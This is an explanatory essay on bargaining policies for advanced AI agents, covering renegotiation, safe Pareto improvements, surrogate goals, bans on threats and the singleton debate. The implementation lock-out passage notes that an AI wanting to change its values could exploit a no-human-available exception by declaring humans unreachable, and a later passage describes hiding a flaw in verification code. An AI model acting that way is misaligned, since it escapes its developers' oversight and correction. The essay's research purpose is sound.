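The assistants can clash even though they can read each other's code. Suppose Erin thinks Frank's program will either give way to any program that always chooses Monday or insist on Tuesday regardless. If she thinks the chance that it gives way is above one in three, always choosing Monday gives her a better result on average than settling for Tuesday. If Frank reasons the same way about Tuesday, they never meet. Renegotiation would help if both programs proposed Wednesday as the replacement, but not if Erin's proposed Monday and Frank's proposed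 Tuesday.

In an improved version, each program announces a set of replacements it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick a replacement from the overlap that can't be improved on within it. Erin's set contains Monday and every deal that is worse for her but still gives Frank exactly 1. Frank's set contains Tuesday and every deal that is worse for him but still gives Erin exactly 1. The only outcome in both sets gives them 1 each, so they meet on Wednesday.

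Erin may still get Monday, because the shared rule will choose it over Wednesday if Frank's set includes Monday. Offering the fallback also gives Frank no reason to become more stubborn, because the fallback is worth no more to him than giving in completely.

More generally, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to add fallbacks like Erin's to its set. If all agents do this, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for it, where an outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown that bargainers are guaranteed this minimum when they know each other's strategies exactly. According to a summary by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the newer result holds without that knowledge, even if agents are badly wrong about each other.

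Erin and Frank could do better by tossing a coin between Monday and Tuesday, which would be worth 2 to each on average. But if Erin's set includes the coin toss, the shared rule might choose it even when Frank would have accepted Monday. Suppose the rule always would, and Frank is sure to accept the coin toss. Erin still expects to do better by leaving it out if she thinks he is more likely than not to accept Monday. If both are this optimistic, they both leave it out and end up with Wednesday. In a longer version of their paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with conflicting interests can always hold beliefs that leave them with no more than the minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

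The table applies the guarantee to some earlier examples. Each cell gives the payoff of the first party named, then the second.

| Dispute | If bargaining fails | Each side's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome | Minimum with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin and Frank's meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice's threat against Bob | −2, −100 | 0, −10 | 0, −10 |
| Strongland and Weakville's war | 50, −10 | 0, 0 | 50, 0 |
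| Aliceland and Bobbesia's war | −3, −3 | −5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Bob benefits the most. He can lose no more than the 10 he would have lost by conceding, which is small compared with 100, or with 10,000 at his heavier weights. But his minimum depends on what Alice could demand, and it would fall to −50 if she could demand everything he owns.

The guarantee helps the countries much less. It raises Weakville's minimum from −10 to 0, because Weakville would rather surrender than fight. Strongland's minimum stays at 50, because it would rather fight. The war destroys 60, of which the guarantee recovers only 10, while a simulated war would recover all of it.

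In the last row, the guarantee has no effect. A country that disarms and is then attacked loses 5, and this outcome counts as efficient because the attacker cannot do any better. In a war, each country loses only 3, which is better than the guaranteed minimum, even though an SPI exists that would give each country 1 instead. Renegotiation therefore reliably prevents only conflicts worse than total surrender, such as a nuclear exchange that destroys both sides. Those are probably the most important conflicts to prevent, but many ordinary wars are not that bad for the winner.

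### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof depends on several assumptions about the agents and their situation.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Each agent can read the other's program and be certain that it will run as written | A program has to work out what the other would have done by default |
| Agents commit independently of each other | No agent chooses its program in order to influence the other's choice |
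| Everyone knows all the payoffs and available strategies | Agents must be able to tell which replacements are improvements |
| No agent expects others to punish it for renegotiating or for offering fallbacks | Otherwise it might be safer not to offer them |
| Indifferent agents choose to renegotiate and to accept more fallbacks | The proof shows only that doing so never makes them worse off |
| Agents share a suitable rule for choosing from the overlap | Adding fallbacks must not lead the rule to a worse choice for anyone |
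| Outcomes can be mixed, for example by lottery | Otherwise there may be no suitable fallback |

Some of these assumptions look easy to relax. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks agents with private information could use programs that reveal it only under certain conditions. The shared rule shouldn't cause a dispute either, because each agent can adjust its own set to get the same result under the other's rule. They only have to agree on a rule, as they do on a programming language.

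Independent commitment is a stronger assumption. It rules out agents announcing their programs early to pressure the other side, which is how commitment races begin. It also requires agents either to believe that their choices reveal almost nothing about what others will choose, or to ignore such evidence, as causal decision theory recommends. DiGiovanni cites unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need independence, but says this needs a more careful check.

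The belief that others won't punish renegotiation matters most. Suppose one agent offers a fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who use SPIs. An agent that did bargain harder would lose the fallback that made aggression seem safe. This is a good argument if agents respond to the details of each other's programs. But DiGiovanni reports an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden that agents may avoid responding to such details for fear of exploitation, and look only at whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against every agent that does.

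Finnveden also found a flaw in the published program. The program offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates using sets, even one that has become more demanding about what it will accept, so the other side has little to lose by being greedy. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

### Disagreement over which SPI to use

Strongland and Weakville may both want to replace their war but disagree about how. Strongland proposes a simulated war, which gives it an 80% chance of winning the land. Weakville proposes a coin toss. The simulation would make each country 30 better off than fighting, while the coin toss would make Weakville 60 better off and Strongland no better off. If each insists on its own proposal and offers no fallback, they fight.

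Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. Renegotiation with sets partly solves it because agents can reach the guaranteed minimum without agreeing on a particular SPI. They may still disagree about everything above the minimum, which in this example is 50 of the 60 that war would destroy.

Payments between the players make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld identified each player's favourite SPI in their random games. The table shows how often the players' favourites differed, counting only games where both could gain.

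| Type of commitment | Favourites differ without payments | Favourites differ with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | 35% | 53% |
| Give representatives new goals | 3% | 61% |
| Token game | 39% | 63% |

Payments let both players gain in more token games, but the share of all games in which both can gain and also have the same favourite SPI stays at about 5%, so the players' favourites differ in nearly all the additional games. When their favourites differ, payments also reduce the share of its possible gain that a player gets from the other's favourite SPI, or from a compromise using Nash's formula. Payments allow many more ways to divide the gains, and whatever one player receives the other gives up.

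Real disputes could be harder than these figures suggest, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld assumed that each player knows how much the other values every SPI. Real agents might have different private expectations about how a conflict would go, and might lie about them to get better terms.

### The justification gap

An SPI is better than the default by construction, but agents may have other options they prefer. In the Demand Game example, the SPI raised each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But Aliceland could instead publicly commit to demanding the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does. It would get 2 if Bobbesia yielded and −3 if the two countries went to war. If Aliceland is more than 80% sure that Bobbesia would yield, it prefers this plan to the SPI.

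The usual argument for SPIs shows that agents should prefer an SPI to their default strategies, but not that they should prefer it to every other strategy. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification. Conditional orders can make the SPI stable once both parliaments have issued them, but Aliceland's demand is also stable if Bobbesia responds by yielding.

One reply is to look for an SPI that improves on any strategy, not just the default, which DiGiovanni attempts with renegotiation. Aliceland could put its aggressive plan inside a renegotiation program, which would still demand the desert but include a fallback in case Bobbesia did the same. Under the paper's assumptions, adding renegotiation to Aliceland's preferred strategy would be at least as good for it as using that strategy alone. This closes much of the gap, but only for agents that can read each other's programs,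 and it guarantees only the low minimum.

Oesterheld also discusses having an agent first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, holding everything else fixed, and only then consider other commitments. At the first step, the only alternative is having no surrogate goal, so the agent is right to compare adopting one with the default. However, an agent that already sees a profitable commitment has no obvious reason to decide in that order.

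### Protection from conflict may raise demands

Agents protected by an SPI might demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. The SPI itself needn't change anyone's demands, but agents who know that a clash will do less damage may choose more aggressive strategies before the SPI takes effect.

In the threat game, Alice normally needs at least a one in six chance of a concession to make a threat worthwhile. With the renegotiation guarantee, she loses nothing if Bob refuses, so any chance of a concession is enough. Even if Bob always refuses, she can threaten him without loss, and he may lose up to 10 each time. Bob could avoid this by accepting only fallbacks in which Alice still loses 2, as she would with a threat against a surrogate goal.

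Agents may therefore refuse to join an SPI unless they are confident that joining won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that might give them this confidence:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

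An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it expects most others to join, so it decides to demand 60% of the resource from everyone. It satisfies participation independence because its demand doesn't depend on whether a particular agent joins. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% from an agent it knew wouldn't join. When it meets an outsider who demands 50%, their demands clash, although without the SPI they would have split the resource evenly.

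Participation independence has the clearer justification. If the other side would have made the same demands anyway, joining cannot weaken an agent's bargaining position. Agents in the 2025 model satisfy it automatically, because they choose their programs independently and their default demands stay the same when they renegotiate. The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, though some researchers consider it important. Its main attraction is that it would let an AI company build an SPI into its system without making conflict with outsiders more likely.

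Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to prove. The 2025 result assumes that agents can check this exactly by reading each other's code. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make such checks unnecessary. If a developer gave its AI a surrogate goal and let the AI do all the bargaining, others might need to verify only the change of goal, because an AI that really cared about the surrogate would have its own reasons not to make reckless demands.

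### When everyone expects surrogate goals

In 2021, Vojtech Kovarik asked what would happen once surrogate goals became common enough for both sides to plan around them. An agent may respond identically to the surrogate threat and the default threat, but its owner still chooses that response. An owner who expects only harmless threats has a reason to choose a tougher agent.

In the threat game, Bob's agent originally concedes half the time. Suppose Bob expects Alice to threaten only his surrogate goal, and he cuts the agent's concession rate to one in ten for both kinds of threat.

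| Bob's agent concedes | Bob's average loss from a surrogate threat | Bob's average loss from a default threat | Alice's average gain from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 5 | 55 | 4 |
| One time in ten | 1 | 91 | −0.8 |

The tougher agent is better for Bob if Alice threatens the surrogate goal. But if she foresees this, she may commit to making only default threats, so that toughness would again lead to large losses for him. If Bob chooses the tougher agent and Alice makes this commitment, each thinking they have moved first, Bob loses 91 on average, compared with the 55 he would have lost if neither had known about surrogate goals.

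If owners keep whichever agents earn the most, and losing a conflict no longer hurts, aggressive agents will gradually replace cautious ones without anyone planning it. Kovarik concluded that surrogate goals would work in some settings and fail in others, depending on what happens around the negotiation.

Oesterheld agrees that agents must keep their other decisions unchanged, but considers this more realistic than Kovarik does. He gives the example of two people who send lawyers to negotiate under an SPI and pay them strictly according to their results in the substitute game. The lawyers may know that the substitute threats are harmless, but they still lose money when such a threat succeeds, so they have no reason to be reckless. Begging a lawyer never to give in will have little effect, but a client could still cheat by hiring an unusually aggressive lawyer.

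The condition is also easier to meet if an agent adopts its surrogate goal immediately and makes all its later decisions with that goal in place. Oesterheld sees a bigger problem for someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years. In the meantime, they might make many decisions differently because they expect to be protected, including how to train their AI systems. AI companies could easily be in this position, because they shape a system's bargaining behaviour long before it negotiates over anything important.

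### How early decisions could rule out SPIs

The order of decisions therefore matters. If Bob adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how often to concede, he will already care about the surrogate when he makes that decision. If he fixes the concession rate first, he may set it too low because he expects the surrogate goal to protect him. Threateners who understand this may refuse to target the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such cases *incentive lock-out*, because the agents can still implement an SPI but no longer all want to.

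Waiting could also cause incentive lock-out, because the other side may commit first and SPIs may be harder to agree on after that. The safest approach might be to commit to SPIs early and to particular demands late, but an agent under pressure may do the opposite.

*Implementation lock-out* occurs when agents lose the ability to use SPIs at all. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against the AI drifting from what its developers intended. But if a war between AIs killed all the humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving AI would have to face later threats without one.

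The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and expects this to add very little risk. The exception would need careful wording, because it would apply only when nobody was there to check, and an AI that wanted to change its values could benefit from deciding that no human was available.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks powerful AIs will probably work all this out for themselves, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or their overseers might mistakenly rule out SPIs before anyone has thought carefully about them. An AI could also be very good at research or programming without being good at reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain.

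Another commenter expected smart agents to avoid ruinous conflicts anyway, by using a lottery like Yudkowsky's. DiGiovanni replied that an agent may have committed itself to a threat before it learns of that policy.

For now, the group mainly wants AI companies to keep SPIs possible where doing so takes little effort. It plans to explain the idea to their technical staff and to compile a checklist of decisions that might rule SPIs out. It has also considered asking companies to include good material on SPIs in their training data. The group is wary of going further, because a general warning against early commitments could also delay the commitments that SPIs need.

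Keeping SPIs available does not ensure that anyone uses them before a conflict begins. Oesterheld and Sauerberg raised this concern. The agenda acknowledges it but gives it less emphasis, because asking companies not to rule out SPIs is less controversial than asking companies to prioritize them.

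## Whether these policies would make a world of many powers safe enough

If powerful agents adopted these policies in time, how much of the extortion argument still held would depend on which ones they chose, because the policies count against different premises. Refusing to concede and bargaining by ROSE both count against the premise that agents can profit from threatening one another. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) do not affect that premise, but they count against the claim that the harm from threats could outweigh the good. None of these policies counts against the premise that a singleton would end threats between top-level powers, but an enforced ban on threats might also end them without a single ruler.

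### What each policy leaves behind

A world of many powers can lose value in three ways: targets hand over resources, threateners carry out threats, and some agents do harm for its own sake.

| Policy | Resources handed over | Harm from executed threats | Harm done for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Prevents it | Prevents it if threateners expect refusal, can increase it if they don't | No effect |
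| ROSE | Prevents most of it if both sides use the rule | Prevents most of it if both sides use the rule | Target must pay full price to stop it |
| Accepting unfair demands some of the time | Makes demands unprofitable, though some succeed | Some remains by design | No effect |
| Surrogate goals | Little effect | Prevents it when threats target the surrogate | No effect |
| SPIs with renegotiation | Little effect, or an increase if demands rise | Target loses no more than by conceding | No effect |
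| Enforced ban on threats | Prevents it if enforcement works | Prevents it if enforcement works | No effect, unless the ban covers the harmful act itself |

Surrogate goals and SPIs barely change the first column for the same reason that they are easier to accept than refusal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, and that nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. DiGiovanni likewise favours SPIs partly because they preserve each side's bargaining power. But this also means that a strong threatener can keep collecting. If extortionists took 1% of everybody else's resources each year, they would have taken half of them after 69 years.

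*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges this gap and warns that a malicious agent could use the proceeds to grow more powerful. It recommends combining surrogate goals with other measures against extortion. It also mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cap how bad an agent considers any outcome. The cap would give threateners less leverage, but a threat that was carried out would be just as bad by the agent's original values.

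The last column is the hardest to deal with. An agent that runs a harsh farm only because it is cheaper will stop for a small payment, but one that enjoys cruelty will charge more, if it is willing to stop at all. In the earlier ROSE example, Bob owed Alice 30 for giving up a pleasure worth 30 to her. He owns 50, so he could buy off only one agent like her.

### How much the remaining harm matters

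Let the best possible future be worth 1. If executed threats use a share *f* of all resources to produce the worst possible things, and bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the future is worth (1 − *f*) − *wf*.

| Weight on bads | 1% of resources | 0.1% of resources | 0.01% of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
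| 1,000 | −9.01 | −0.001 | 0.90 |

If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, a tenfold cut in executed threats turns a future slightly worse than nothing into one worth 90% of the best. If they weigh 1,000 times as much, the same cut still leaves the value just below zero. For someone who weighs bads and goods equally, the cut hardly changes the value. Two people could therefore agree completely about game theory and still disagree about whether the policies make the world safe enough.

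In Forethought's series, MacAskill gives his own weight on bads as roughly 4 to 10, after allowing for moral uncertainty. With that weight, spending 1% of resources on executed threats would cost only 5 to 11 percentage points if everybody else used their resources as well as possible. If the other 99% instead achieved only the 5% to 10% of their potential that MacAskill expects, the same threats would destroy at least two-fifths of the future's value and could make it negative. Cutting them tenfold would reduce the loss to between 4% and 20%. (His estimate of 5% to 10% may already allow for some threats, in which case these losses are too high.)

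Refusal policies are meant to reduce *f*, while surrogate goals redirect the spending to something harmless without changing *f*. If Alice burns money instead of tormenting animals, the money is still lost, but the −*wf* term disappears. At a weight of 1,000, with 1% of resources going to executed threats, surrogate goals would have to deflect just over 90% of that spending to keep the future's value positive. If they deflected 98%, the future would be worth 0.79.

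Combining the two policies could work better than either alone, but they would probably fail in the same cases. If refusal cut executed threats from 1% of resources to 0.1% and surrogate goals deflected 90% of the remaining threats, the future would be worth 0.90 even at a weight of 1,000. However, a threatener that enjoys causing harm is the most likely to ignore a refusal policy and has the least reason to switch to a harmless surrogate. If such agents controlled 0.1% of all resources and spent everything on what others abhor, the future would be slightly worse than nothing at that weight, however well everyone else bargained.

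### What the policies need from the world

Nearly all these policies work better if agents can verify each other's commitments. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi doubts that AI systems will find this easy. If future systems resemble much larger versions of today's machine-learning models, they may understand their own code no better than we understand our brains.

People can read a program's code and still miss a deliberate flaw. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert judges but accept fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A country could then get credit for dismantling warheads that it had secretly kept. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that this trick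 might have failed in a language that allows formal proofs, but the parties could still misinterpret what a program does. Someone could hide a similar flaw in a renegotiation program that appears to accept fallbacks.

The policies differ in how many agents have to adopt them. One agent can adopt a surrogate goal by itself, and two can agree on an SPI whatever the rest of the world does. Refusing to give in to threats protects a lone adopter only if threateners can see that policy. If only part of a population refuses and threateners can't see it, the outcome can be worse than if no one refused.

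Outsiders can have influence out of proportion to their size. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and ability to bombard Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence. Outsiders could also threaten a powerful AI without attacking it directly. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that if an AI system learned its goals from human preferences, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people.

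Strong defences would help only against some threats. Assadi imagines conditions in which attack is so difficult that societies can safely ignore their competitors, so they would have little to fear from threats of invasion. But Alice could still torment animals on her own land, and her defences would keep out anyone who wanted to stop her.

A singleton might also need these policies eventually. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. If two of them later came within reach of each other, they would form a multipolar world.

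### Binding promises and binding threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". People will more easily trust an AI system if it can bind itself to erase their private information. But systems that can bind themselves may also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high.

Escrow, in which a third party holds money until certain conditions are met, has the same two uses. Jon Hovi and collaborators have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums as security for their compliance, and Assadi suggests doing the same for peace treaties. One of Ellsberg's blackmailers could use a similar account to deposit money they would lose if they backed down. Cryptographic escrow services with no central operator already exist, and Assadi says people typically use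 them for ransomware and other crimes.

Even so, promises and threats don't need exactly the same tools. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only if several parties consent. Either kind can be unconditional or can depend on what others do. Alice's threat has to be conditional, because Bob has no reason to pay if she will torment the animals anyway. It also has to take effect without Bob's consent, since he would never give it.

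A society could therefore support only those commitment devices that require the consent of everyone they affect. Courts already do something similar when they enforce contracts but release people who signed under duress. Assadi describes a more futuristic example, "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements.

This separation would be imperfect. Several powers could consent to a joint commitment to threaten somebody else. An AI that can rewrite its own goals doesn't need anyone's consent to make a commitment. Some useful commitments, including a refusal policy, are unilateral.

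The order in which these abilities arrive could also matter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that unilateral, unconditional commitments may be the most accessible, while unilateral conditional ones are typically much harder to construct. If AI systems gain the easier ability first, they could use it, before anyone can make a binding threat, to commit to never giving in. But they could also each commit to taking 60% of a disputed resource, which is how commitment races go wrong, and they could not yet make the conditional commitments that renegotiation requires.

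### Defining a threat in law

The powers could agree to ban threats and punish anyone who makes them, instead of leaving each agent to protect itself. National laws already do part of this, since threatening a crime, especially violence, is often itself a crime. But in their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that laws tend to set a high bar for what counts as blackmail. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. No legal system yet draws a line that rules out the threats that worry them, which they take as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

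A broad definition of extortion would cover threats that people consider legitimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives criminal prosecution as an example. The ban itself would rely on threats to punish powerful agents that don't give up extortion. It could also create a new form of extortion, in which one agent threatens to accuse another falsely unless the other pays.

The European Union has tried to define coercion between states. Its anti-coercion regulation, in force since December 2023, covers foreign countries that apply or threaten trade or investment measures to push the Union or a member state into a particular choice. The European Commission's *Anti-Coercion Instrument* says such practices "unduly interfere with the legitimate sovereign choices" of the Union and its members. Payoffs alone cannot determine which interference is undue or which choices are legitimate. The Union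 also applies this rule to disputes where it is the target, whereas a worldwide ban would need a definition that both sides accepted.

International law avoids this problem when the threatened act is illegal. The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* forbids its members to "use or threaten to use nuclear weapons", so nobody has to decide whether a particular nuclear threat is fair. A ban on extortion could prohibit a list of terrible acts, whatever the motive. Nobody would need to distinguish a threat from a toll, and the ban would also cover harm done for its own sake. Alice would lose only her leverage if she has no other use for tormented animals.

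The powers would still have to agree on the list. Forethought's essay warns that a majority may ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Its example is the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Agents might also pretend to abhor whatever their rivals enjoy, to get it banned.

### Whether everyone would accept a ban

The strongest powers would give up the most leverage by renouncing threats. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2023), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, argue that a government's economic power over others comes from combining threats across separate economic activities. A government with many economic ties to other countries would therefore lose a valuable tool.

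The nuclear treaty shows a similar pattern. By September 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. The nuclear powers had still not joined when the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The states that have renounced nuclear threats are therefore mostly states that couldn't have made them. This is imperfect evidence about a ban on threats alone, because the treaty also prohibits developing, testing and possessing the weapons, according to the *Treaty overview* from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

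Powers might be more willing to accept a ban before they know who will be strong. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about values. People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may now accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew.

Likely targets could also pay strong powers to join. In the threat game, if Bob concedes half the time, Alice gains 4 on average from each threat and Bob loses 55. If Bob paid Alice 20 for each threat she gave up, both would be better off. But agents who expected such payments would have a reason to first build up their ability to make threats.

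### Whether a ban would be a singleton

A ban could work without a central enforcer if it were self-enforcing, like Bostrom's universal moral code. Once enough agents followed it and could monitor one another, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

Small communities sometimes manage this. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. Assadi cites them as an example of coordination without outside authority, since they monitored each other and enforced the rules themselves. But a fisher who cheats gets only a few extra fish, whereas at a weight of 1,000, a cheat with 0.1% of the world's resources could cancel out all the value in the rest of the world.

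A ban on threats that could restrain the strongest powers might count as a singleton. If it only prohibited threats, it would seem to fall short of Bostrom's definition, because it would leave taxation and territory largely to its members. But enforcers who could overpower any member would also have the force to control taxation and territory, whether or not the rules allowed it.

Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which withholds help with civilian nuclear power from countries it believes are trying to build weapons in violation of the non-proliferation treaty, but cannot compel them to stop. Assadi argues that if such bodies could directly enforce their decisions, they would have become a world government. The boundary is blurred, though, and Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to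 1789.

A weak ban may therefore fail to restrain the powers that matter most, while a strong one would probably create a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. Anyone who supports a strong ban accepts much of the extortion argument's conclusion, though not rule by one actor. The ban's members would keep their own resources and values. Bob would still have his 50 units and could go on paying for kinder farms, whereas a ruler like Alice would take everything. The main danger is that the enforcers might seize power. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies to guard against some kinds of failure.

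### One controller or many powers

If an effective ban isn't possible, the choice is between many powers that rely on their own bargaining policies and one actor in charge. The best argument for one actor is that those policies can't prevent all harm. Some agents may be cruel for the sake of cruelty, and if the harm they do is given heavy moral weight, even a few of them could outweigh everything else. A controller with good values could stop them.

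Such a controller could also prevent harms unrelated to extortion. Assadi describes digital minds that copy and modify themselves, and gradually change under competition to work harder. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness gives them no economic advantage. This could happen even if nobody ever made a threat.

The best argument for many powers is that a single controller might have the wrong values. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates what the parties would give up by gambling on such a contest. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, while deep ecologists want to preserve nature. If each side has an even chance of complete victory, worth 100,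 the contest is worth 50 to each. They could instead eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. This compromise might be worth 60 to each side.

Threats that are carried out could wipe out this advantage. The table shows what share of resources would have to go to the things welfarists consider the worst possible before the compromise became no better for them than the contest. That share depends on what the ecologists would do if they won.

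| Weight on bads | Victorious ecologists do nothing the welfarists value or abhor | Victorious ecologists spend 1% of resources on the worst things |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.94% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

If the ecologists would be harmless rulers, heavier weights strongly favour the contest. At a weight of 1,000, the welfarists should prefer it once threats take up more than 0.01% of all resources. But if the ecologists would do even a little of what the welfarists most abhor, the threshold never falls below 0.5%, because the heavy weights also count against a bad ruler. For someone with very heavy weights, the better choice is the one that would produce less of the worst things on average.

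These figures favour the contest, because they assume that fighting it causes no losses and involves no threats. But choosing the controller carefully could improve the odds. If the welfarists had more than a 60% chance of a controller who shared their values, and the alternative was harmless, they would prefer a single controller even to a threat-free compromise.
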